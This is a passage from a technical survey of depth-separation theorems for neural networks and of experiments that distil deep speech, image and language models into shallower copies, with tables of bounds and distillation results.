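Even so, the case k = 2 settles an open question. Earlier proofs of a gap between one and two hidden layers either limited the copy's weights or used unbounded inputs, and Safran's theorem does neither. Cutting off the tail of Eldan and Shamir's distribution would not have been enough, because a copy with unlimited weights could have all of its error in the removed tail.

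### Exact copies on well-behaved inputs

The extreme scales are unnecessary if the copy has to be exact. Safran constructs another function on [−1, 1]^d, with outputs between 0 and 1 and R·L/I of at most 2d. A network with three hidden layers (depth 4) and polynomial width can compute it, but an exact copy with two hidden layers needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first layer. This is because the function has exponentially many points where no network with one hidden layer can match it on any neighbourhood, however small. At each of these points some first-layer unit has to switch, and no unit can cover more than d of them. This establishes readings (a) and (b) but gives no minimum error.

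Krishnan and Mossel give a function that is hard to compute only when the output must be exact. It takes n bits, where bit i determines whether the i-th prime is included, and returns the square root of the product of the included primes. A network of constant width computes it with n + 1 layers. Any exact network with D layers and width w must have w^D of order at least 2^n, so for 100 bits an exact copy with two hidden layers (D = 3) needs a width of roughly 10^10, ignoring constants.

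On bit inputs, a ReLU network's output is always a sum of numbers from a fixed set, which has one number for each path through the network. The 2^n square roots have no linear relations with rational coefficients, so a network with too few paths cannot produce them all. But networks of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the first N binary digits of the answer, even when N grows as a power of n. In practice, a surrogate that is correct to a hundred digits is as good as an exact one.

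### Gaussian inputs and a computer-checked proof

*Depth Separation for Neural Networks Under Gaussian Measure* (Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira, October 2026) proves a depth separation for an ordinary distribution, in which every input is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. By contrast, Eldan and Shamir's density is the square of the Fourier transform of a ball's indicator function. Bortolotto and colleagues checked all their theorems and lemmas in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

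Their function is sin(4π√d·‖x‖²). Two hidden layers approximate it to a root-mean-square error of ε with a width of order d^(5/2)·(d + log(1/ε))/ε. With one hidden layer, for any ε below some fixed constant, the width must be at least of order

2^(d/4) / (d + log(1/ε))²,

if both networks keep their weights below a constant times d + log(1/ε).

To prove this, Bortolotto and colleagues split functions into parts of different polynomial degree and measure how much of a rapidly oscillating radial function a single unit can capture. On the high-degree parts, a unit has almost no overlap with a radial function, because the unit varies in only one direction and a random direction in d dimensions rarely points close to any given axis. At degree d the overlap is at most about 2^(−d/4). A shallow network that approximates the radial function must therefore use exponentially many units or have each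 unit make an exponentially large contribution, with the contributions almost entirely cancelling in the sum. The limit on the weights excludes the second option.

The theorem does not specify the fixed error constant, so it is another instance of (c) without a usable percentage. If all the hidden constants were 1 and ε were 0.1, the shallow copy's minimum width would exceed the deeper network's width only above about 180 inputs.

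The inputs are now natural, but the function is unnatural because it oscillates so fast. With 100 input coordinates, the squared length averages 100, and the sine completes a full wave each time the squared length changes by 0.05. Two input vectors whose lengths differ by about 0.0125% can therefore give opposite outputs. There is some evidence that gradient-based training has trouble learning functions that oscillate this fast, so a trained original network may be unlikely to compute one.

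### Why no proof covers ordinary functions at greater depth

The exponential radius in Safran's theorem may be hard to remove. In 2020 Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir showed that proving such gaps for well-behaved functions and inputs would solve old problems about threshold circuits, networks whose inputs are bits and whose units output 1 if their weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Among other conditions, nearly all well-behaved inputs must lie within a radius polynomial in d, and Safran's inputs violate this.

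For a whole number z, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 if z is 0 or more and 0 if it is negative, so two ReLU units can replace a threshold gate. Krishnan and Mossel show that a proof that shallow ReLU networks cannot decide some yes-or-no question about bits therefore also proves that threshold circuits of similar depth cannot decide it. Vardi and Shamir's reduction extends this connection to functions with real inputs. The table, which follows Safran's account, shows what an exponential gap between an efficient deeper network with a fixed number of layers and an inefficient copy would imply when the functions and inputs are well-behaved.

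| Hidden layers in the copy | Depth of the copy | Consequence for threshold circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | None known |
| 3 | 4 | Separates some greater fixed depth from depth 2 with unrestricted weights |
| 4 | 5 | Separates some greater fixed depth from depth 3 |
| 5 or more | 6 or more | Separates some greater fixed depth from depth 4 or more, which most known methods cannot do |

The last row reflects a theorem by Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich. If secure pseudorandom functions exist, then no argument in a broad class, including most known proofs of circuit lower bounds, can give superpolynomial lower bounds for circuits that can compute such functions. Threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute the leading candidates for pseudorandom functions.

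These circuit problems were still far from a solution in November 2026. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), the best lower bound for depth-2 threshold circuits with unrestricted weights was about n^2.5 for n inputs, and there was no superpolynomial bound for depth 3. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results that an OpenAI model had produced by October 7, has 40 groups of papers on theoretical computer science, and none of their titles mentions threshold circuits. But the list includes a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4, which came after decades of much smaller gains. The circuit problems could also be solved quickly.

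The natural next target is therefore a copy with two hidden layers, because a gap there has no known consequences for circuits. For copies with three or more hidden layers, nobody can currently prove an exponential gap for functions that vary moderately over an ordinary range of inputs. Small copies of these functions may still not exist, but the argument from depth is unproven in that case.

The table compares the approximation results, listing the number of hidden layers in the original and then in the copy. Only the results in the last two rows guarantee a copy of polynomial size.

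| Result | Target | Inputs | Limit on the copy's weights | Error of small copies | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telgarsky (many layers, far fewer) | Sawtooth of one variable | Uniform from 0 to 1 | None | Loss near 100% for one hidden layer at k = 20 | Slope of 2^k |
| Eldan and Shamir (2, 1) | Signed spherical shells | Heavy-tailed | None | Above a fixed constant | About d² shells and a specially built distribution |
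| Daniely (2, 1) | sin(πd³⟨x, x′⟩) | Two unit spheres | 2^d | Above about 0.0003 | Fast oscillation, very low error |
| Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2, 1) | Odd-or-even rule on bits | Tiny cubes in the unit ball | C, which weakens the bound as it grows | Loss above 1% | Weight limit, exponentially many isolated clusters |
| Safran (k, k − 1) | Nested copies of a tent | Cubes at exponential distance | None | Loss of at least 50% | Exponential input radius or slope |
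| Bortolotto and colleagues (2, 1) | sin(4π√d·‖x‖²) | Standard normal | A constant times d + log(1/ε) | Above a fixed, unspecified constant | Fast oscillation, weight limit |
| Safran, Eldan and Shamir (any, 1) | Any radial function with slope at most 1 | Anything in the unit ball | None | Any fixed ε is achievable | Width may be a huge power of d |
| Hsu and colleagues (any, 1) | Any function with bounded slope | Uniform on a cube | None | Any fixed ε is achievable | Uniform inputs, and width may be a huge power of d |

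## Functions that deep networks learn and shallow ones cannot approximate

The depth separations for ReLU networks concern functions that some deep network can compute. But a surrogate approximates a trained network, and training may reach only a small part of what an architecture can compute. If training never produces the functions that shallow networks cannot approximate, the argument from depth does not apply to any trained network.

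### Data with detail at every scale

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied depth separation with fractal data. Their simplest case starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and removes the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n steps. This leaves 2^n intervals of length 3^(−n), an early stage of the Cantor set. Inputs in these intervals are labeled "yes" and inputs in the gaps "no", with half the examples in each class.

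A ReLU network with 2n hidden layers (depth 2n + 1) and ten units per layer labels every example correctly, as long as the "yes" examples keep a small distance from the edges of their intervals. It folds the two halves of the set onto each other, so later layers can process both halves at once. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 2^n − 1 units to do the same, because no straight piece of its output can be positive on two intervals and negative in the gap between them.

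How well a smaller network can do depends on which gaps the "no" examples come from. Suppose that n = 10 and the "no" examples are split equally among the gaps from all ten steps. A network with three hidden layers (depth 4) of 160 units can handle the gaps from the first five steps, so it is wrong on at most 25% of examples. If all the "no" examples come from the smallest gaps instead, any network with too few straight pieces is wrong on nearly half of all examples, which is no better than a constant answer.

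Training fails in this last case, even for a network deep enough to compute the labels. After many steps, the remaining intervals cover so little of the line that a randomly initialized network probably has no unit that switches inside any of them, so its output is a straight line across each interval. The "no" examples lie in the middle third of the interval with "yes" examples on both sides, so tilting the line does not improve the fit, and the gradient over the whole distribution is exactly zero. For a network with 100 layers of ten units, the theorem guarantees a zero gradient with 99% probability at n = 39. The intervals are then about 2.5 × 10^(−19) wide, too narrow for 64-bit numbers near 1 to resolve.

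The proof covers the gradient at the start of training. Training on samples adds noise that moves the weights, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the error surface is so flat that this noise is very unlikely to lead to a better solution. They conjecture that, for all data, gradient-based training of a deep network also fails if the error of shallower networks is exponentially close to one half.

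Trained networks did show milder separations in their experiments. On a two-dimensional Cantor set with five levels and 50,000 training examples, wide enough networks of depth 5 (four hidden layers) reached almost zero error when the "no" examples were spread evenly over the levels. Shallower networks did worse. The accuracy of the best depth-5 networks fell sharply as more of the "no" examples moved to the finest level.

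### Learnable functions have weak shallow approximations

*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proved part of the conjecture for a much wider range of targets. It uses the hinge loss, the average of max(1 − y·g(x), 0), where y is the correct label (+1 or −1) and g(x) is the network's output. A network that always outputs 0 has a hinge loss of 1. A class of networks weakly approximates a sequence of targets f₁, f₂, … if, for some polynomial p, its best hinge loss on every fₙ is at most 1 − 1/p(n).

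The theorem applies to inputs distributed uniformly over the cube [0, 1]^d, with d fixed while n grows. Let α(n) be a function that grows faster than any polynomial. Suppose that no ReLU network with two hidden layers (depth 3) and width 2d·α(n)^d has a hinge loss below 1 − 1/α(n) on fₙ. Then gradient descent on a network of any depth, with polynomially many weights and steps, lowers the loss by at most a polynomial in n divided by α(n), which is negligible for large n.

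The proof uses the derivative of the network's output with respect to each weight. Near a standard random initialization, this derivative is a function of the input with a moderate slope, so a network with two hidden layers can approximate it. The gradient of the loss for that weight depends on the correlation between this function and the target. If networks with two hidden layers can't even weakly approximate the target, all these correlations are tiny and the weights barely change.

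The theorem assumes that each training step uses the exact gradient over the whole distribution and that the trained network has differentiable activations, which excludes ReLU. Extending it to training on one example at a time would be much harder because networks trained this way can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, as Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020.

Telgarsky's sawtooth meets the condition. Malach and colleagues prove that networks with at most √n layers and polynomial width have a hinge loss exponentially close to 1 on its yes-or-no version with n tent maps. Gradient descent therefore can't learn this version, even on a network deep enough to compute it. They attribute the failure to the target's steepness.

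Statistical-query algorithms receive slightly inaccurate averages over the data instead of individual examples. Most learning methods can work this way. An efficient algorithm of this type can weakly learn a class of targets if and only if weighted sums of the same polynomially many features can weakly approximate every target in the class.

This rules out learning parity on two bit strings, at least when the parity is over an unknown subset of the positions. On uniform inputs, polynomial-size networks with one hidden layer can't weakly approximate this function when the subset contains a fixed fraction of the positions. But depth isn't always the obstacle to learning, because one hidden layer of ReLU units can compute ordinary parity on any subset of n bits, and no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn that function either.

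These theorems make it unlikely that a trained original computes a function on which every small shallow copy is nearly worthless, but learnability in this sense doesn't imply that a good small copy exists. If p(n) = n³ and n = 100, a copy with a hinge loss of 99.9999% counts as a weak approximation. The width, 2d·α(n)^d, can also be enormous. With α(n) = 1,000 and ten inputs, it is 2 × 10^31.

### The deep quadratic function

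Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, found a function that a deep network can learn but a restricted class of shallow networks can't approximate well. It takes d inputs, each +1 or −1, where d is a power of two. It multiplies inputs in pairs, then multiplies those products in pairs, and so on up to the product of all the inputs. The output is a weighted sum of all these products. For d = 8, one such function is

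f(x) = (1/√3) · [ ½·(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2)·(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ ].

The general definition allows any pairing at each level. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, every product has mean zero and no two products are correlated. The variance of f is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 1. Each of the three levels contributes a third of the variance, and with d inputs each level contributes 1/log₂ d.

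The lower bound applies to networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, a width polynomial in d and smooth activations such as tanh, the sigmoid or GELU. Each weight matrix must also have a limited spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Ren and colleagues replace each activation with a polynomial that is accurate over its usual input range. The norm limit keeps this range narrow, so a low-degree polynomial is enough. The degrees multiply across layers, but because the number of layers is fixed, their product stays far below √d.

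A polynomial of such low degree is uncorrelated with every product of √d or more inputs, and those products make up at least a third of the variance of f. The shallow network's root-mean-square error is therefore at least ¼ for all large enough d. Its squared error is at least 1/16, which is 6.25% of the squared error of the best constant. If the norm limits stay fixed as d grows, the polynomial's degree is at most a power of log d. The network then captures only a shrinking share of the levels, and its loss approaches 100% of the best constant's.

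This establishes reading (c) for a function that an algorithm can learn, but d may have to be very large. With all constants set to 1, the paper's bound on the degree for one hidden layer is (log d)^12, which drops below √d only when d exceeds about 10^49. The true degree may be much lower, but the theorem gives no usable figure for a network of realistic size.

### How the deep network learns it

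The learning algorithm finds the products one level at a time. At each layer, it forms every product of at most two terms, drawn from the raw inputs and the products kept from the previous layer. For each candidate product in turn, it adjusts only that product's weight, starting from zero, by gradient descent to reduce the squared error on f. If the weight is then below a threshold, the algorithm resets it to zero.

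With eight inputs, the first layer keeps the four of the 28 input pairs that are correlated with f. The second layer multiplies these pairs two at a time and keeps x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅x₆x₇x₈, but discards products that don't occur in f, such as x₁x₂x₅x₆. The third layer finds the product of all eight inputs. If two candidates give the same product, the algorithm fits the first, and the second then explains nothing more. With 1,024 inputs there are 2^1024 possible products, but each layer checks only about 2.1 million.

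This procedure is far from ordinary training, which updates all the weights in all the layers together. It trains each layer separately on fresh samples, one weight at a time, and uses units designed to multiply. Ren and colleagues list end-to-end gradient training and more standard architectures as goals for later work. Their guarantee is also polynomial only in a loose sense. For 1,024 inputs and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, it requires roughly 10^36 examples per layer if the hidden constant is 1. Far fewer would probably be enough in practice, since a million examples can distinguish the smallest coefficient, 0.014, from zero. The trained network can be rewritten as log₂ d + 3 ordinary layers of weights and cosine activations.

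The result doesn't conflict with the theorems of Malach and colleagues. The products of two inputs account for 1/log₂ d of the variance, so a shallow network that computes only those has a loss of 1 − 1/log₂ d. This easily meets the definition of weak approximation, although with 1,024 inputs the loss is 90%. The algorithm depends on this weak signal because it has to find the pairs before it can find anything else.

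### Shallow copies without the norm limit

The deep quadratic function is hard only for the restricted class of networks in the theorem. It has d/2 products of two inputs, d/4 of four inputs and so on, or d − 1 products in total. If each input has the features 1 and x, every product is a rank-1 tensor, so the coefficient tensor has a CP decomposition with at most d − 1 terms. For 1,024 inputs, a shallow product-pooling network with 1,023 channels can therefore compute the function exactly. But a shallow copy of almost any deep product-pooling network with 1,024 inputs and two channels in its first hidden layer must have at least 2^512 channels.

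Multiplication isn't necessary either. Ren and colleagues show that a single cosine unit can multiply any set S of inputs that are +1 or −1:

product of the inputs in S = cos( (π/2) · (|S| − sum of the inputs in S) ).

Each −1 in the set changes the angle by π, which flips the sign. They use this identity to rewrite the trained deep network, but it also gives an exact copy with one hidden layer of d − 1 units. No weight in that layer exceeds π/2, but one unit has 1,024 weights of that size, so the layer's spectral norm is at least 50. The lower bound for one hidden layer excludes this copy because of its norm, not its width, since the theorem allows a spectral norm of at most d^(1/512), or about 1.01.

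ReLU units can do the same with a zigzag function of the sum, using |S| units for each product. The table compares surrogates for the function with 1,024 inputs, but the result in its first row holds only when d is large enough.

| Surrogate | Size | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of smooth hidden layers with limited spectral norm | Any polynomial width | At least 6.25% |
| One hidden layer of cosine units | 1,023 units | 0 |
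| One hidden layer of ReLU units | 10,240 units | 0 |
| Shallow product-pooling network | 1,023 channels | 0 |
| Weighted sum of products of two inputs | 512 terms | 90% |
| Decision tree that tests single inputs | Ten questions deep | At least 70% |

The last row follows from the same reasoning about degree. A tree of depth at most ten computes a polynomial of degree at most ten, so it misses every product of 16 or more inputs, which make up seven of the ten levels. For other functions that the algorithm learns, a tree is the ideal surrogate. These include every decision tree of moderate depth in which no input appears more than once, since a surrogate tree can represent it exactly.

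How hard a function is to approximate therefore depends on both the function and the class of surrogates. Knowing that a trained network computes a "deep" function is not enough to predict how badly a shallow surrogate will do.

The exact copies may also be hard to find by training on the original's outputs, because they contain odd-or-even rules on hundreds of inputs, which statistical-query algorithms can't learn in isolation. Someone with access to the original's weights could read off the 1,023 products directly, but the list would be harder to follow than the deep description of the function, which is to keep multiplying in pairs and add up the results.

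### What gradient descent favours in product-pooling networks

*Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Razin, Maman and Cohen, 2022) shows theoretically that ordinary gradient descent on deep product-pooling networks tends to favour functions with low hierarchical tensor rank. Hierarchical tensor rank is a list of matrix ranks, one for each split of the input that follows the network's tree, such as the left half against the right half.

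They divide the network into local components. In a network that pools pairs, a component consists of one channel's weights for its two inputs and the weights on its output. Let σ be the product of the lengths of these three weight vectors. With very small steps and a start near zero, σ changes at the rate

dσ/dt = 3 · σ^(4/3) · a(t),

where a(t) measures how well the component points in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. Small components therefore grow slowly and large ones quickly. Suppose that two components start at 0.01 and 0.001 and always have the same a(t). By the time the first has grown to 1, the second has reached only 0.004. If training stops soon after that, the second component contributes almost nothing.

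Razin and colleagues also prove that a network whose surplus components are small enough is close to one of low hierarchical rank. They haven't fully proved that training minimizes this rank, because their argument depends on the larger component staying at least as well aligned as the smaller one throughout training, which nobody has confirmed. In their simulations, the components grew one after another, and training recovered a tensor of low hierarchical rank from some of its entries.

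Low hierarchical rank doesn't guarantee a small CP rank, because it is measured only across splits that follow the tree. The odd-even split doesn't follow the tree, and the rank across it can still be exponential. If training lowers the hierarchical ranks from 100 to 2 in a typical network with 32 patches, the lower bound on the CP rank falls from 10^32 to 65,536 but still grows exponentially with the number of patches.

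One function can have lower hierarchical ranks than another but a much higher CP rank. With 32 inputs, the deep quadratic function has a CP rank of at most 31 and ranks of up to 3 for splits that follow the tree. Those ranks are low because each block of inputs affects the rest only through a constant, its sum of products and the product of all its inputs. The product of pairs with δ = 1 has ranks of at most 2 for the same splits, but a CP rank of 65,536.

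Razin and colleagues recount earlier work showing that gradient descent favours low CP rank when it trains a shallow product-pooling network. The equation has the same form, with whole CP terms in place of local components. Training therefore seems to favour functions that are simple in the format of the network being trained, so there is no particular reason to expect a trained deep network to have a small shallow copy.

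In a product-pooling network, low hierarchical rank means weak dependence between distant parts of the input. Razin and colleagues tested whether training also tends to produce weak long-range dependence in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, two standard image networks with ReLU units. In one task, the network had to decide whether two small pictures in a larger image belonged to the same class. In another, it had to decide whether a dashed path connected two circles. Test accuracy fell as the pictures moved apart or the path grew longer, often to chance. Adding a training term that rewards dependence between distant regions raised accuracy considerably without any change to the architecture, so these networks could represent the long-range dependence, but ordinary training didn't produce it.

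## Shallower copies of speech, image and language networks

The theorems about training don't give the error of the best shallow copy of any particular network. Since 2013, researchers have measured such errors by training shallower copies of networks for speech, images and text. If a copy disagrees with its original, there are three possible explanations:

- No setting of the copy's weights reproduces the original's function.
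- A good setting exists, but training did not find it.
- The copy matches the original on the transfer data, which are the inputs it learned from, but those inputs don't determine how it behaves on others.

Only the first explanation is a limit on what shallow networks can represent. If a copy already disagrees with the original on the transfer data, the third can't be the whole explanation. The first two are harder to tell apart. Known weights that work rule out the first explanation and a proved lower bound on the error establishes it, but a long search that fails to find good weights does neither.

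### Speech recognizers with one hidden layer

Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained networks with a single hidden layer (depth 2) to imitate an ensemble of nine deep convolutional networks. The ensemble identified phones, the individual sounds of speech, in TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences. Ba and Caruana ran it on 1.1 million short stretches of speech, recorded its 183 output scores for each, and trained the shallow networks to match those scores by squared error. They used the scores from before conversion to probabilities, because the conversion makes most of the differences between unlikely answers too small to affect the training.

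| Network | Hidden layers | Weights | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 units, learned from the correct labels | 1 | 12 million | 23.1% |
| 400,000 units, learned from the correct labels | 1 | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Fully connected network | 3 | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Single convolutional network | 4 | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Ensemble of nine convolutional networks (the original) | 4 each | 125 million | 18.5% |
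| Copy of the ensemble, 8,000 units | 1 | 12 million | 21.6% |
| Copy of the ensemble, 400,000 units | 1 | 180 million | 20.0% |

The smaller copy did slightly better than a network of the same size with three hidden layers, and better than the same shallow architecture trained on the correct labels. One hidden layer of 8,000 units can therefore reach an error of 21.6%, but ordinary training on the labels didn't find weights that do. Ba and Caruana conclude that depth "may make learning easier, but may not always be essential".

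Neither copy matched the ensemble it imitated. Ba and Caruana attribute the gap to the transfer data. They had no extra recordings, so they reused the ones that the ensemble had learned from, on which its outputs may be least typical. They also found that copies of more accurate originals were more accurate, which suggests that the copies hadn't reached the highest accuracy their size allows. But they didn't test whether more recordings would close the gap.

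Although these copies are shallow, the larger one has about 14 times as many weights as a single convolutional network, and even the smaller one is too big for a person to understand by reading it. The experiment is evidence against the idea that these speech recognizers need depth, but it doesn't show that they have readable surrogates. People who want readable surrogates usually train decision trees or, for language models, replacement models that keep the original's layers.

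### Image classifiers with fewer convolutional layers

Ba and Caruana also tested shallow copies on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Networks without convolution did badly at any depth, so they gave the copy one convolutional layer followed by a layer of 30,000 ordinary units, making two hidden layers (depth 3). The copy had about 70 million weights and reached an error of 14.2%, compared with 11.0% for the ensemble of four deeper networks it imitated. These two error rates are consistent with the copy and the ensemble agreeing on anywhere from 74.8% to 96.8% of the test images.

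Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, point out that this copy was about 30 times as large as one of the deep networks. They repeated the experiment with a better original and a fixed budget of weights for the copies. Their original was an ensemble of 16 networks, each with eight convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers (depth 11), and its test accuracy was 93.8%. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest and largest copies. The last column gives the minimum and maximum rates at which the largest copies could disagree with the original, given the two accuracies.

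| Convolutional layers in the copy | Hidden layers in total | Accuracy, 1 million weights | Accuracy, 31.6 million weights | Disagreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 91.3% | 92.6% | 1.2% to 13.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 90.7% | 92.3% | 1.5% to 13.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 87.9% | 90.3% | 3.5% to 15.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 84.5% | 87.7% | 6.1% to 18.5% |
| 0 | 5 | 66.4% | 71.5% | 22.3% to 34.7% |
| 0 | 2 | 66.2% | 74.3% | 19.5% to 31.9% |
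| 0 | 1 | 65.8% | 70.2% | 23.6% to 36.0% |

Accuracy fell as the copies lost convolutional layers. Among the largest copies, it fell by 0.3 percentage points from four layers to three, 2.0 from three to two, and 2.6 from two to one. Removing convolution altogether lowered accuracy much more. When both copies had two hidden layers, the one without convolution was 13.4 points less accurate, and extra depth didn't help.

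Weight sharing probably explains much of that drop. A fully connected layer can compute anything a convolutional layer can, but it needs separate weights for every position. It would need 32,768 units and about 100 million weights to reproduce a layer of 32 filters on a 32 × 32 colour image, which is more than Urban and colleagues allowed. The worst results in the table therefore mainly reflect the removal of convolution.

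Depth still mattered. The smallest copy with two convolutional layers was slightly more accurate than the largest copy with one, although it had about a thirtieth of the weights. Among copies with one convolutional layer, each roughly threefold increase in size improved accuracy by less (1.8 points, then 1.0, then 0.4). These shrinking gains are consistent with an exponential size requirement, but four sizes are too few to establish one. Cohen and Shashua proved that exponential gaps exist, but Urban and colleagues say it is unclear whether such gaps occur outside pathological problems.

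Even the worst copies were far better than a constant answer, which would disagree with the original on about 90% of the images. The largest copy with one hidden layer disagrees 26% to 40% as often as the constant does. But on the sawtooth with 20 tent maps, a small shallow network barely beats a constant.

A shallow copy might fail only because it was trained badly. To reduce that risk, Urban and colleagues used Bayesian optimization, an automatic search that uses earlier results to choose each new combination of learning rate, layer widths and other settings. This makes careless training an unlikely explanation for a copy's failure, but it can't rule out the existence of better weights. The transfer data were shifted, rescaled and recoloured versions of the original training photographs, so poor coverage of the possible inputs could also explain a failure.

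### Copies that can match their original but don't

In the central experiments of *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) ruled out the first explanation by giving the copy the same architecture as the original. The copy could therefore match the original exactly if it had the same weights. The researchers measured fidelity as well as accuracy.

On an easy task, with enough transfer images, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of test images. The original was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained on only 200 handwritten digits. But for ResNet-56, a much deeper network trained on the 100 classes of photographs in CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added synthetic images to the transfer data. When the original was an ensemble of five such networks, agreement reached 86% with the best of many ways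 of varying the transfer images.

Part of that agreement arose because good classifiers label many images correctly and so agree on them, whether or not one imitates the other. Stanton and colleagues also distilled copies from a second, independently trained original, and these often agreed with the first original almost as well as its own copies did.

Chlenski and colleagues found something similar in language models that answered yes-or-no questions. They compared how strongly Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o favoured one answer over the other. Across all questions, r², the share of the variation in one model's scores explained by the other's, was 0.66. It fell to 0.42 for questions whose correct answer was yes and 0.35 for those whose correct answer was no. Across all pairs of their eleven models, the median r² was 0.72 for the answers but 0.45 for the effect of deleting a sentence from the input.

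To find out why the ResNet copies failed, Stanton and colleagues examined the transfer data. Adding synthetic images raised agreement on new images, so coverage had some effect. But the extra images also made the transfer data harder to fit. The copy agreed with the original on only 95% of the data it had trained on when 50,000 synthetic images were used, and on only 60% when the heaviest image distortions were used.

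They then looked at the training itself, using the smaller ResNet-20. Agreement on the transfer data was 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Starting the copy from the original's untrained initial weights made no difference to agreement. They also started it at weights partway between random ones and the original's trained weights. When the starting point was a quarter of the way to the original or less, training ended in a worse solution. At 37.5% of the way, agreement rose to nearly 100%, so the copy had enough capacity and the obstacle was training.

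If a ResNet-20 can't learn to copy another ResNet-20, and a shallower copy agrees with the original on 75% of inputs, the missing layers may explain very little of the disagreement. A fair test would also train a copy with all the layers, and attribute only the difference between the two copies' agreement rates to depth.

Accuracy can even be a misleading sign of fidelity. When Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-56 into another ResNet-56 with little transfer data, the copy was more accurate than the original, and its accuracy fell as its fidelity rose. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that copies that agree more with their originals also gain more accuracy from distillation on small datasets, but there too, fidelity never reached 100%.

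### What GPT-2 lost when it lost half its layers

Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector for every token (a word or part of a word). Each layer adds an update to these vectors. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network with one hidden layer then processes each token separately. A transformer layer contains several layers of weights, so the number of transformer layers isn't comparable with the depths in the theorems.

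Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights, with DistilGPT-2, which has six layers and 82 million. Victor Sanh and colleagues made DistilGPT-2 in 2019 by taking every other layer of GPT-2 and training the smaller network to predict text and to match GPT-2's output probabilities. DistilGPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia articles is 49.3, compared with 33.0 for GPT-2. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing from, so lower is better.

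This average hides very different effects on particular abilities. Earlier researchers had traced two of GPT-2's abilities to circuits, which are groups of heads that together produce a behaviour. One circuit completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with the name that appears only once. GPT-2 ranks the right name higher in 94.8% of such prompts and DistilGPT-2 in only 35.2%. The two models must therefore disagree on at least 59.6% of the prompts, which is more than if DistilGPT-2 chose between the two names at random. DistilGPT-2 may favour names it has seen more often, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't test this.

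The other circuit completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Here accuracy falls only from 94.0% to 87.3%. In GPT-2, a head in layer 9 attends to the starting year and helps rule out earlier years. A head in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 has almost the same attention pattern (average correlation 0.945).

Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as active remapping of the head into a shallower network. A simpler possibility is that the ability survived because Sanh and colleagues happened to keep the layer containing the head when they initialized DistilGPT-2 from a selection of GPT-2's layers. The two matching heads have the same number within their layers, which is consistent with this explanation.

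They explain the difference by proposing that a circuit survives if its critical steps fit into six layers. Both circuits depend on heads in GPT-2's last three layers, so the position of the heads can't be the reason, but the name circuit has more stages that must run in sequence. This explanation is still a guess because it rests on two circuits and one pair of models. The study also can't show which of the three explanations of failure is correct. Nobody searched for six-layer weights that produce the right name, and the transfer text may have contained few sentences that require choosing it.

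### Whether later layers compute something new

A copy of a language model without its later layers should lose little if those layers only refine an answer that earlier layers have already found, but much more if they build on intermediate results. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found more evidence of refinement, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B.

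Researchers skipped one layer of a language model at a time and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed them a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. In a second test, they skipped the layer only for the earlier part of a text. Apart from a few layers at the very top, skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, so these layers don't seem to produce intermediate results that the model uses again.

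They also turned the vectors at each layer directly into predictions. These predictions moved steadily towards the final one from about the middle of the network onwards. Harder maths problems, or questions that require more steps, did not make the model rely on later layers. They also fitted linear maps from the layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seems to spread a similar computation over more layers.

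This is encouraging for shallower copies, but layers that refine a prediction aren't necessarily redundant. In the same experiments, skipping a late layer changed the model's probabilities for the current token about as much as skipping an early one. Most of the measurements also come from small samples, such as ten maths problems.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) later qualified the result about difficulty. It tested models on chains of relations between people or things and found that they used more layers to combine information from different tokens as the chains grew longer. The effect was strongest in models trained with fewer constraints.

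Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured directly how much layers depend on each other. Let h be the vector that enters layer i, and let gᵢ and gⱼ be the updates that layer i and a later layer j compute. The part of layer j's update that exists only because layer i came first is

gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h).

If this value is zero, the layers work independently. For larger groups, Kim and Lim run every possible subset of the layers and subtract everything that smaller groups explain, which leaves only what all the layers produce together. They divide the length of this remainder by the length of the last layer's actual update.

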